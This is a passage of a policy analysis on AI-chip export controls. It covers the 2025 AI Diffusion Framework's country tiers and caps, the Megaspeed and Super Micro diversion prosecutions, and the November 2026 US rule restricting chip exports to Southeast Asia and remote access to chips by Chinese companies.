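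The national lists did not match exactly. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* names France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden among the EU states with their own lists. Because goods move freely inside the EU, a trader could bring a machine from a country that controls it to one that does not and export it from there. EU law only partly addressed this. A government may require a licence for an item on another member state's list, and the Commission publishes the lists together for that purpose, most recently in July 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026).

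A uniform EU control was harder, because the Commission could generally amend the common list only to follow changes agreed by the international regimes. Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024) reported that EU ministers discussed a new law for controls that Russia had blocked. The Commission then found a way to use the existing law. In May 2025 the member states told it that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". Covington's *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026* (2026) explains that the Commission treated these as commitments under the regime, even though Russia had kept them off the regime's list.

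The resulting update, which took effect on 15 November 2025, added quantum computers, advanced computing chips, and equipment for printing, etching and depositing circuits, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. The Commission used the same method in September 2026 to add machines for inspecting extreme-ultraviolet masks, equipment for cleaning single wafers and more types of advanced computing chip, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). Britain plans similar changes, due to take effect on 1 December, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026).

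By 2026 the members had come close to a common list without Russia, but two countries with identical lists could still treat the same Chinese customer differently.

### What allied law allows

The CSIS study of allied law compares export controls by item, customer, use and service. Allies are strongest on item controls. EU states may list extra items on grounds of public security or human rights, a power the Dutch used in 2023. Japan acted under its 1949 foreign trade law.

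US allies are weaker on the other three. The United States keeps an Entity List of named companies that need licences to buy American goods. The EU had no equivalent when CSIS made its comparison in 2025, and had to use sanctions law to target a particular company. Japan's list of restricted customers covered only those linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. Taiwan went further in June 2025, when it added Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC to its own list. Most allied controls on use likewise cover only weapons and military purposes, whereas the United States restricts exports for making advanced chips in China, whatever the chips are for.

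No ally has a close equivalent of the foreign direct product rule either. In December 2024 the United States extended that rule to some foreign chipmaking machines that contain any chip made with American tools, which in practice means almost any chip. It exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls. The United States may take over licensing decisions from allies that do not match its controls.

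CSIS concludes that allies do less partly because they lack legal powers, but that enforcement capacity and willingness also matter. The Dutch and Japanese measures support this, since both governments found the power they needed in existing law once they decided to act. Acting is risky because China is a major customer and can retaliate. In March 2022 its ambassador to the Netherlands warned that closer alignment with Washington would have consequences, and China has since expanded its own export controls and used them against Japan and European companies.

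### Can small coalitions last?

Small coalitions are fast, and they can leave out a member that wants to obstruct them. Three governments agreed on the main limits on chipmaking machines in months, and they were nearly enough because so few companies make the machines. CSIS suggests groups modelled on the G7 that would include South Korea, Australia and the Netherlands. It also considers the American licence exception more flexible than a new treaty body, since countries can join one technology at a time.

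No country has to keep cooperating in a small group. CSIS warns that if partners do not adopt equivalent controls, the United States may apply its own law abroad instead. European governments have also been wary of any coalition that names China as its target. Small groups also leave out most of the world. CSIS counts fewer than 40 countries willing to enforce strict controls and nearly 150 with weak oversight, through which goods can still move.

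In March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and cut back contact with foreign governments. The second Trump administration has also bargained over export controls in trade talks with China. SIPRI thinks this erodes the trust that cooperation needs. A Dutch minister who refuses a licence for security reasons looks foolish if Washington later trades away its own restriction.

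Even so, the EU and Britain kept extending their lists in 2025 and 2026 while American officials were less involved. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* found that a growing number of states had adopted items proposed in Wassenaar. The shared lists seem able to survive a period of American neglect, probably because EU law now keeps them up to date. Agreement on whom to refuse depends much more on regular diplomacy, because no common rule settles it.

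The dispute in 2026 is about that second kind of agreement. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, proposes working with partner states to apply American restrictions to their exports of chipmaking equipment. Supporters of tighter controls, such as Chen and Tozzi in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2026), also want the United States to rally its partners. SIPRI reports that some American observers expect the effort to fail unless Washington resumes negotiations with those partners. On 30 November 2026, Euronews reported in *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* that the EU had told Washington not to impose its China chip restrictions on Europe. European governments responded to Washington in much the same way over the gas pipeline in 1982.

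## The three-tier AI chip rule of January 2025

American chip policy had divided Europe before the MATCH Act. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It sorted every country into three tiers for AI chips and left 17 of the EU's 27 members out of the top one. It also offered more chips to buyers who secured them well, a more direct attempt to reward good conduct with access than any Cold War embargo. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, so there are no leaks or delays to measure. Its text still shows how conditional access could work, and allies' protests show how they felt about being ranked.

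### Three tiers and a national cap

Earlier rules required a licence for advanced AI chips mainly when they were going to countries on the security, missile and arms-embargo lists, or to companies based in China and other embargoed states. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the requirement to the whole world and created exceptions whose terms depended on the buyer's country.

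The top tier held 18 destinations. Ten were EU members (Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland), and the others were Britain, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. A company based in a top-tier destination could buy as many chips as it wanted for use inside the group. It only had to sign a certificate promising not to pass the chips to outsiders, or rent them to outsiders for training the largest models, without American permission. In the bottom tier, the arms-embargoed countries and Macau still faced a presumption of refusal.

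Almost everyone else was in the middle tier, including India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland. So were several NATO members: Greece, Portugal, Poland and the three Baltic states. BIS said it had favoured places whose governments worked to prevent diversion and whose companies were likely to use AI in ways that served American and allied interests. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* infers that there was also an unofficial test of whether a country's re-export controls and enforcement matched American ones. That is hard to check within the EU, because all members apply the same export-control regulation and the rule did not compare Polish and Spanish enforcement. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic had reached the top tier for computer exports in 1999 but were not in the top tier of the 2025 rule.

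Each middle-tier country could receive 790 million TPP of advanced chips under licence from 2025 to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,830, so the cap was equivalent to roughly 49,900 H100s (CSIS gets 49,901). BIS would presume approval of licence applications until a country reached its cap and refuse them after that. Chips bought before 2025 did not count towards the cap, and a country could replace chips that broke. India and Malta had the same cap, which was about a third of the number of H100s in xAI's Colossus cluster by June 2025.

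CSIS warned that the cap would shrink, since 50,000 H100s are equivalent to only about 13,000 of NVIDIA's newer GB300s. This drop is partly an effect of counting chips, because the smaller number of newer chips has the same total TPP. The main constraint would have come from keeping the cap at 790 million TPP for three years while everyone else grew. CSIS cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the performance of AI hardware doubles every 1.9 years, so the cap would have been a steadily smaller share of what American companies were installing.

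The 1990s computer tiers set limits per machine, so buyers could get around them by linking ordinary machines into clusters. The 2025 rule avoided this weakness by capping a country's total chips, regardless of which machines used them, although chips below the performance threshold still did not count toward the cap.

Small orders were also exempt from the national cap. Any buyer outside the arms-embargoed countries could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, which is about 1,700 H100s. The seller had to ship directly to the buyer, without a distributor, and get a statement that the buyer had not used up its allowance. The rule did not limit the number of buyers, so thirty unrelated companies using their full allowances could have brought more chips into a country in one year than the cap permitted in three. BIS was concerned about frontier model training, and none of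 these companies would have had enough chips for that on its own.

### Approved data-centre operators

Companies that wanted more could apply to become validated end users, meaning operators that BIS had vetted in advance. There were two kinds.

A universal operator had to be based in the United States or one of the 18 favoured destinations. With one approval it could build data centres anywhere except the arms-embargoed countries and Macau. It could put no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the favoured group and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. An American operator also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

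A company from a middle-tier country could become a national operator, but it needed separate approval for each country where it wanted to build. Its chip limit rose every few months. BIS set the limits to keep such a company about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size needed to train the most advanced models.

| Limit | TPP | H100s, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer's small orders, per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
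| One middle-tier country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| The same country, with the largest increase for government assurances | 1,580 million | 99,800 |
| One national operator in one country, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 |
| One national operator in one country, end of 2026 | 4,272.75 million | 269,900 |
| One national operator in one country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 319,900 |

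By 2027, a single approved company could have held more than six times as many chips as its whole country could get under the cap, and the company's chips did not count against the cap. The rule was unclear about whether the country's government had to reach an agreement with Washington. One passage made an agreement a condition of approval, while another only allowed officials to seek one.

BIS required both kinds of operator to follow 19 guidelines. Their data centres had to meet the standard that the American government sets for cloud services handling its most sensitive unclassified data, and an independent assessor had to certify this every year. Server areas could not have windows, and guards had to patrol around the clock unless the site had an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Operators also had to track chips in transit and vet anyone who could enter alone.

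The rules were stricter for the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about five times what GPT-4 took. An operator had to keep these weights on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave through each connection. If a thief could still steal the model through a connection within six months, the operator had to restrict that connection to a reviewed interface for running or adjusting the model. Operators had until January 2026 to meet the main standards for buildings, software and staff.

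Twice a year, operators had to report how many chips they had at each site and any they had lost, damaged or resold. They also had to open their records and facilities to BIS, and risked losing their status if they refused an inspection. The 1998 computer law had left the checking to officials, who made little progress in China, whereas the 2025 rule made operators count their own chips.

### Access as a reward

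BIS justified the rule on safety as well as military grounds. It argued that releasing the technology in stages would give "a fuller understanding of the risks posed by each generation of AI models" and time to develop safeguards before the strongest models and largest clusters spread. Approved operators could not train models above the 10^26 threshold outside the favoured countries, or for companies based outside them, so the riskiest training would stay where governments could watch it. People in the middle tier could still use the best models through apps and programming interfaces, on which the rule put no new limits.

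BIS also expected the caps to push companies to seek approved status. A company without it would have had to share its country's 50,000 chips with other buyers. A government could raise its cap by up to 100 percent by promising to protect chips in line with American security interests, but the list of countries that had given such assurances was blank when the rule came out.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, had proposed a more ambitious version in September 2024. His *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* starts with national laws requiring developers to notify their government of large training runs, assess the risks beforehand and share safety test results. An International AI Agency would check whether each country enforced such laws. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, participating states would refuse large quantities of advanced chips to any country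 the agency had not found compliant. Belfield models the agreement on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars its members from exporting nuclear material to states that do not accept international safeguards.

Belfield considers the threat credible because advanced chips go out of date quickly, so a developer has to keep buying them. Only a few countries produce them, so the agreement needs only a few active members. Those members would also have a reason to enforce it, since a country that offered lax rules and plentiful chips would undercut both their safety rules and their companies. A country that stopped complying could regain access by complying again.

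Belfield lists three drawbacks. States that were refused chips would have more reason to smuggle them, build their own or find methods that need fewer. The agreement would divide countries into those allowed a dangerous capability and those denied it, which many states also complain about in the nuclear treaty. It could also increase tension with China. Belfield has a fair answer on China, because existing controls already shut it out, and his scheme, unlike the Diffusion rule, would give it a way back in if outsiders could verify its assurances.

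Hendrycks and colleagues, who compare advanced chips to enriched uranium, propose methods closer to the rule's. Sellers would apply for licences that named the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Companies with a good record could skip the licence if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors, helped by tamper-evident cameras, would check the chips on site against the declared inventory and confirm that chips their owners declared obsolete had been destroyed. They also suggest that if the United States guarded its chips carefully, this might encourage China to guard its own, because neither country wants terrorists to have them.

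The uranium comparison supports tracking chips much better than it supports capping them. Inspectors could account for every chip in Switzerland without limiting Switzerland to 50,000. BIS gave the best defence of the caps, which is that companies would have had little reason to accept expensive security conditions if they could buy the same chips without them. But the incentive for governments was weaker than it could have been. The 1985 offer promised neutral countries the same treatment as CoCom members. Under the 2025 rule, a middle-tier government could at most double its cap, and the rule set out no steps for reaching the top tier.

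### Secure storage or safe development?

BIS wrote that buyers meeting "robust security and safety standards" would get large quantities of chips, but the 19 guidelines were nearly all about security. They covered the operator's military ties, suppliers, buildings, staff and record-keeping. The ones closest to AI development restricted where an operator could train the largest models and store their weights, and prohibited uses that enabled human-rights abuses. None of them required anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities, publish the results or admit an outside evaluator, so an operator could have met every guideline while renting its chips to a developer that did no safety testing.

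Some of the conditions had more to do with rivalry with China than with security or safety. An operator had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies based in China and the other embargoed states. Even non-American operators also had to follow American limits on investment in Chinese technology. CSIS points out that many middle-tier countries had built their networks with Chinese equipment because it was cheap, so replacing it would have been expensive.

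The guidelines also exempted the intentional publication of weights, so a developer could post online a model that an operator had to protect with vetted staff and limits on data flow. BIS justified not controlling open-weight models on the grounds that they were weaker than the best closed ones and that independent researchers used them to study risks. This was a reasonable judgement about the models of early 2025, but it meant the rule protected developers from theft without limiting what they could release.

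The rule also set its heaviest conditions where frontier training could not take place. Operators in the middle tier needed approval to build large clusters and still could not train the largest models there, while a company in a favoured country could buy chips after signing a certificate. The rule did not cover American developers buying chips for data centres at home, because those purchases were not exports. The American duty to report safety tests on the largest models came from a separate order, Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked a week after the Diffusion rule took effect. The Diffusion rule could keep large training runs in countries able to oversee them, but it did not require those countries to provide oversight. Under Belfield's scheme, they would have needed working safety laws to keep importing chips.

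In the rule's defence, storing model weights securely is a large part of AI safety. BIS noted that someone who holds the weights can more easily strip out a model's safeguards, and nobody can recall a stolen copy. A duty to test also belongs more naturally to the developer than to the data centre's owner. But BIS did attach human rights conditions to what customers did with the chips, so it was willing to regulate more than security. It could have required operators to rent their largest clusters only to developers that tested their models and shared the results with a government. That condition would have brought the rule much closer to Belfield's proposal.

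### Objections and replies

The chip industry objected before the rule was released. NVIDIA, Microsoft and Oracle had lobbied against it, according to Fortune (2025), and Virtualization Review (2025) reported that two trade associations, one for chipmakers and one for chip-equipment makers, had written to President Biden to complain. NVIDIA called the rule "sweeping overreach" and said that officials had drafted it in secret, according to a second Fortune (2025) report. NVIDIA had a clear commercial interest in opposing the rule, since it earned more abroad than in the United States and had over 80 percent of the market for AI processors.

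NVIDIA also argued, inaccurately, that the government had for decades avoided dictating the sale of mainstream computers. The computer tiers of the 1990s soon covered machines with a single mass-market processor. That precedent could have helped NVIDIA's case, though, because officials had to keep raising the limits.

*H200*, James Lewis's essay on past controls, argues that such restrictions mostly create competitors. After the United States blocked exports of satellite parts, the EU subsidised its own component makers, and foreign firms advertised their products as free of American rules. American software companies were losing ground abroad until Washington relaxed its encryption controls in 1999. Lewis expected similar results from the Diffusion rule. The encryption case is less discouraging than he suggests, since by his own account American firms outcompeted their foreign rivals after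 the change. Advanced AI chips are also harder to replace than satellite parts. CSIS, which was critical of the rule, thought Huawei was at least one to two generations behind NVIDIA and could not fill the gap in the short term.

Cloud companies disliked the limits on where they could build. Oracle was planning to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which CSIS thought would probably break the 7 percent limit. Malaysia stood to lose the most. Its data-centre capacity was expected to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts of that. For a defender of the rule, that lease is a reason to limit Malaysia, because a Chinese company could use chips there that it could not import, but it is a weaker reason to limit Portugal.

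In February, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was in Warsaw to announce a $700 million expansion of the company's data centres. In Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, he wrote that the rule left leaders of partners like Poland asking why they had been relegated. The rule was unlikely to block the expansion. CSIS priced 50,000 H100s at roughly $1.25 billion, or $25,000 each. At that price, the entire $700 million would have bought about 28,000 chips, well under Poland's cap. Microsoft could also have applied to be a universal operator. Its stronger complaint was about uncertainty, because companies plan data centres many years ahead and BIS had set no caps beyond 2027.

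On the day the rule took effect, the European Commission's *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU an economic opportunity for the United States and "not a security risk". Members of the European Parliament complained that the tiers would disrupt the single market, according to the Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). They had a point, because a German company that bought chips under the top-tier exception had to promise not to transfer them to a company in Poland without American permission, even though goods move freely between EU countries. *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, from the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, warned that unequal access could cause tension inside the EU and might leave countries like Poland importing the most advanced models instead of building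 them.

The broadest objection was that middle-tier countries would turn away from the United States. According to Semafor (2025), Smith wrote that Beijing was using the rule to argue that countries could not rely on Washington, while China would supply what they needed. CSIS thought a slower drift was more likely, in which some of these countries built modest AI industries that depended on neither power. It also saw a push towards open-weight models, since the new control on weights did not apply to published ones and Chinese companies were leading contributors of them.

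The rule would probably have limited computing power in few countries, as is often argued, because the United States and the favoured countries already had over three-quarters of AI data-centre capacity. But it would probably still have mattered politically. CSIS argues that forbidding countries to try is quite different from telling them they were never going to win. Some middle-tier countries would have gained from the rule. Buyers in the Gulf and Central Asia had previously needed a licence for any advanced chip, and the rule would have let them make small purchases without one.

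### Abandoned in May 2025, rescinded in November 2026

On 13 May 2025 BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, and its head told staff not to enforce it, according to Reed Smith (2025), a law firm. The same day, BIS issued new warnings about selling chips that would help train AI models for military uses in the arms-embargoed countries. The caps never stopped a shipment, and no operator had to pass an inspection under the 19 guidelines. It is unknown whether a company in Malaysia or Poland would have paid for windowless server rooms and annual audits to get 100,000 chips, or would have bought less powerful ones from China.

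The four months of protest are weak evidence on that point, because they came while a new administration was deciding what to do with its predecessor's rule. Everyone who objected had a reason to predict the worst. Virkkunen and Šefčovič wrote that they looked forward to working with the next administration, and NVIDIA praised Trump's first term in its statement. Four months was also too short for a country to change its supplier. The protests are better evidence that countries cared about their rank, since Poland, a close ally, complained even though the large investment it was expecting would have fitted under the cap.

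The abandoned text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026 and noted that it had "never been enforced". The new rule dropped the worldwide licence requirement and the caps but kept a licence requirement for a much shorter list of countries, including Malaysia, which CSIS had expected the 2025 caps to hurt most.

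## Megaspeed and the November 2026 rule: chips through third countries

BIS put Malaysia and Singapore on its November list because it thinks chips sold there are too likely to end up in China. The best-known example is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that signed contracts for billions of dollars of Nvidia hardware in 2024 and 2025. American prosecutors allege that a Chinese businessman financed some of its servers and had them sent to China. They have not charged Megaspeed itself, and the company says its business is lawful.

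The case involves two different activities. The first is moving servers from Southeast Asia to a Chinese data centre, which is illegal without an American licence. The second is keeping the servers in Malaysia or Indonesia while a Chinese company uses them over a network, which American rules did not clearly forbid until November 2026. The criminal charges concern the first activity, while most of what is known about Megaspeed's own contracts fits the second.

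### The charges

The court case began in March 2026 with three men connected to Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker. Yih-Shyan Liaw co-founded the company, Ruei-Tsang Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was an outside broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged method. Liaw and Chang got an unnamed company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and delivered them to the buyer through Taiwan. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. The buyer's executives and the defendants prepared false papers naming the buyer as the final user.

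The unnamed company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

Super Micro's compliance staff, and later the Commerce Department, wanted to see the machines. According to the indictment, the defendants had filled the storage sites with thousands of dummy servers, which were nonworking physical copies. Security cameras filmed Sun and another broker removing labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and putting them on the dummies and their boxes. Richard Mueller had moved VAX computers through front companies in South Africa in 1983, apparently without needing dummy computers.

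On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, to the case and named Megaspeed for the first time. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that Shao used his companies to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and for customers in China. Some of Megaspeed's customers allegedly had ties to the Chinese military. The department told reporters that one of Shao's companies makes parts for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

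Only Sun has pleaded guilty so far, in October 2026. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and Chang and Shao are fugitives, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S'pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Super Micro, which faces no charges, blames "three rogue individuals" for evading its checks. Nvidia is not accused either, Oreskovic (2026) reports in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, although it has delayed a quarterly filing while it looks into possible export violations.

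It is unclear how much of the $2.5 billion was for Megaspeed. Super Micro says it stopped doing business with Megaspeed in February 2025, two months before the $510 million in shipments. If that is right, either the unnamed buyer was a different company, or Megaspeed was still getting Super Micro servers through orders in someone else's name. Prosecutors say Shao's companies existed to place such orders, but no court has tested that claim.

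### Megaspeed's own records

Reuters obtained internal Megaspeed documents with 110 entries from 2024 and 2025 that total about $13.3 billion. The total overstates the company's business because it includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) carries Reuters' account of the largest entries. Reuters could not establish which deals went through, who used all the equipment or whether anyone had obtained the necessary licences.

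Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, placed its biggest orders with Aivres Systems, a Californian company. Aivres has ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the United States has blacklisted. These orders are separate from the Super Micro servers in the criminal case. The chip counts below assume the usual eight chips in each server, and 72 in each GB300 "module" because its $3.2 million price is roughly that of a full rack.

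| Order by Speedmatrix | Price | Price per unit | Chips, approximately | H100 equivalents by TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 249 GB300 modules | $804 million | $3.2 million | 17,900 | 69,000 |
| 2,362 H100 servers | $578 million | $245,000 | 18,900 | 18,900 |
| 2,248 H200 servers | $547 million | $243,000 | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| 1,088 H100 servers | $265 million | $244,000 | 8,700 | 8,700 |
| 818 H200 servers | $199 million | $243,000 | 6,500 | 6,500 |

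If Aivres delivered all of it, one subsidiary would have acquired the equivalent of about 121,000 H100s. The abandoned 2025 rule would have capped Malaysia's ordinary licensed imports over three years at less than half that number.

Some entries seem to describe the same machines twice, once when Megaspeed bought them and again when it rented them out. The tenant was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns. Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 H200 servers, and Apex had a $445 million agreement for 2,248 "computing modules". Another agreement, for $1.1 billion, gave Apex 44,820 petaflops of computing power. That is exactly 180 petaflops for each of the 249 GB300 modules, which is the speed of a rack of 72 such chips on 16-bit numbers. If these entries match, Alibaba's unit was renting nearly three-quarters of the computing power in the table.

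Apex also seems to have paid for much of the hardware in advance. Two entries from March 2025 list refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 modules and $1.52 billion for 440, or about $3.45 million per module. Both entries amend the same agreement, so the second may replace the first. Speedmatrix's modules cost $3.2 million each, or about $3.8 million with the extra components it ordered. A tenant that deposits nearly the full price of a machine is close to owning it, even if the machine is in Malaysia under another company's name.

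None of this shows that the machines went to China. The matching numbers fit an ordinary rental business, and Alibaba would not need to smuggle servers that it could use from Hangzhou. In November 2026, BIS nevertheless put Apex and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on its Entity List, saying they posed a significant risk of involvement in diversion, according to Telecompaper's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary in chip crackdown*. The US government also blacklisted Megaspeed. Liang (2026) reported in *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* that Alibaba called the listing of Apex erroneous, denied diverting any chips and promised to fight it.

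The most awkward entry for Nvidia is the GB300 order, dated July 2025, a month after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Either Aivres never filled the order, or Nvidia's refusal did not bind a reseller that already had the racks or could get them. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, told senators that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably came from its "customer's customer's customer". The order suggests that he was partly right, but a manufacturer that knows a suspect buyer's name can also make its resellers refuse that buyer.

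### How many chips reach China

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because CNAS worked largely from public reports and had to judge how much smuggling went unreported. Smuggled chips would hardly matter to Chinese AI developers at the low end of the range but would be one of their main sources of computing power at the high end.

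The following month, the Financial Times reviewed sales contracts and company filings, spoke to people in the trade, and concluded that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls in spring 2025. The figure is a minimum because this method finds only deals that left a paper trail.

Court cases offer a third way to estimate the trade. At the roughly $244,000 per server that Speedmatrix agreed to pay, the $510 million in the Super Micro case would buy about 2,100 servers, or nearly 17,000 chips. These shipments fell within the three months the Financial Times covered and would be half its total. Either one alleged scheme dominated the trade, or the newspaper's minimum was well below the real figure. The full $2.5 billion would buy about 82,000 chips over two years. That is eight times the low end of the CNAS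 estimate for 2024, but it covers a longer period, and prosecutors have not published how many of those servers reached China.

The conversion is rough because newer chips cost more, so the same money would buy fewer chips in a shipment of Blackwell servers. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) describes a separate indictment from October 2026, which would add about 10,000 chips at the same price. But adding up the cases wouldn't give a reliable total, because investigators find only some schemes, and the cases they do find may share suppliers and customers.

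On balance, the evidence since CNAS made its estimate suggests that a figure near 10,000 a year is too low. It gives much less indication of whether the real figure is 100,000 or 400,000.

### Enforcement in Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore is not obliged to enforce American export controls that it has not adopted, so its police have relied on ordinary offences such as fraud. In February 2025 prosecutors there charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled server suppliers about who would use the machines. The minister for home affairs valued the servers at about $390 million.

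The Megaspeed inquiry has produced less. Police investigated suspected false declarations over server purchases and found insufficient evidence that the company's former chief executive had committed an offence. They warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role, and Singapore barred her from returning. Investigations of the company and six other people continue, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Singaporean officers nevertheless joined BIS agents in inspecting Megaspeed's premises in June 2025, a form of cooperation that China never gave American investigators in the 1990s.

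In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit to send high-performance American AI chips out of the country, including chips that are only passing through. Exporters must notify the trade ministry at least 30 days in advance. Smugglers who use unmarked boxes will not apply, but the requirement makes their undeclared shipments an offence under Malaysian law, so customs officers no longer need to prove that someone broke an American rule before they act.

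The permit covers only chips that leave Malaysia. A data centre in Johor, the state next to Singapore, can rent all its machines to a Chinese company without applying for a permit. The Malaysian government has little reason to object, because those tenants fill buildings that Malaysia wants. The United States would have to limit this use itself.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

Under the rule, sellers need an American licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Megaspeed's records list subsidiaries or projects in the first four. The commerce secretary can add more countries, and the Bureau of Industry and Security warns that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in American export rules. CoCom never threatened neutral countries so openly, but the United States also had less to offer them.

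Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need these licences, provided that the exporter reports the shipments. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. The exemption is sensible if the worry is that a buyer will vanish, since American prosecutors can reach an American company. It also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors, and a Malaysian operator could reasonably suspect that this was partly intended, as European engineers did of the CoCom rules.

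The second part of the rule applies everywhere in the world. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or to their subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million TPP. Dividing that by the H100's TPP gives:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 758 H100s

The threshold equals about 95 H200 servers, which would have cost Speedmatrix $23 million, or about 200 of the newer GB300s, which would fill fewer than three racks. Apex may have been renting 2,248 H200 servers, about 24 times the threshold.

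The limit is low for a rule about frontier training. Running continuously at their peak 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would take more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, the size of training run that the 2025 rule singled out. But BIS also wants to restrict running advanced models, and a few hundred chips are useful for that. It cites military and intelligence reasons, such as weapons design and cyber-espionage, but not how carefully the tenant tests its models.

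The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, meaning sites that share work and data as a unit. A Chinese company could apparently rent 750 H100s in each of ten unlinked data centres without any operator needing a licence. Those 7,500 chips could run models for a great many users but would be poorly suited to training one large model. Linking the sites would make them useful for training but would also bring them under the rule.

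Several provisions deal with simpler ways round the limit. An operator that bought chips for local customers needs a licence if it later lets companies from embargoed countries use more than the threshold. Chips remain controlled when they are built into a foreign-made machine. Operators and sellers must check who owns their customers, directly and indirectly, so a renter can't escape by signing through a Singapore subsidiary, as Alibaba did with Apex. Sellers are liable if they have "knowledge", which in American export law includes being aware that something is highly probable.

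The exemption for "commercial recommender systems" will be harder to police. These programs choose which videos or products a user sees, and BIS considers them a smaller threat. But they run on the same chips as language models, and nobody can tell from outside a building which is running. Inspectors of American computers abroad had the same problem in the 1990s.

Data centres that were already renting more than the threshold to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. After that they face "future export restrictions". Officials will review applications case by case. BIS calls the measure a logical extension of its existing controls on exports to Chinese-owned companies, but the rule also makes claims about the legality of earlier rentals, which Morrison Foerster considers contestable. If BIS is right, some data centres have been breaking the law for years; otherwise,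 US rules allowed those rentals.

The rule should also make it harder for a Chinese company to order its own AI chips in Taiwan through a design firm in, say, Singapore. Foundries must presume that an advanced chip they make for an outside designer is a restricted data-centre chip, unless the designer is approved or can show otherwise. The rule leaves fewer ways to rebut that presumption for designers based in countries to which AI chip exports need a licence.

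Malaysia's data centres will probably bear much of the cost. ByteDance, which CSIS expected to lease nearly a fifth of the country's capacity, may be able to claim the recommender exemption for the part that serves TikTok. Megaspeed's records list Malaysian leases and proposed leases worth about $1.9 billion, including a seven-year, $897 million agreement for 96 megawatts with YTL DC South and a proposed $781 million deal for another 100 megawatts. A landlord that did nothing wrong may be left with an empty building if its tenant can't obtain chips.

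The rule's effect on safety depends on how Chinese developers who rent chips respond. If they switch to smuggled chips, there will no longer be an operator who could report their large training runs to a government. If they end up with fewer chips altogether, the rule will delay their progress somewhat. Case-by-case licences offer a better outcome than either, since BIS could approve a rental on condition that the operator report large training runs and the tenant share its safety tests. That would require BIS to use licences to learn about AI development, which it has never been set up to do.

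### Can BIS enforce it?

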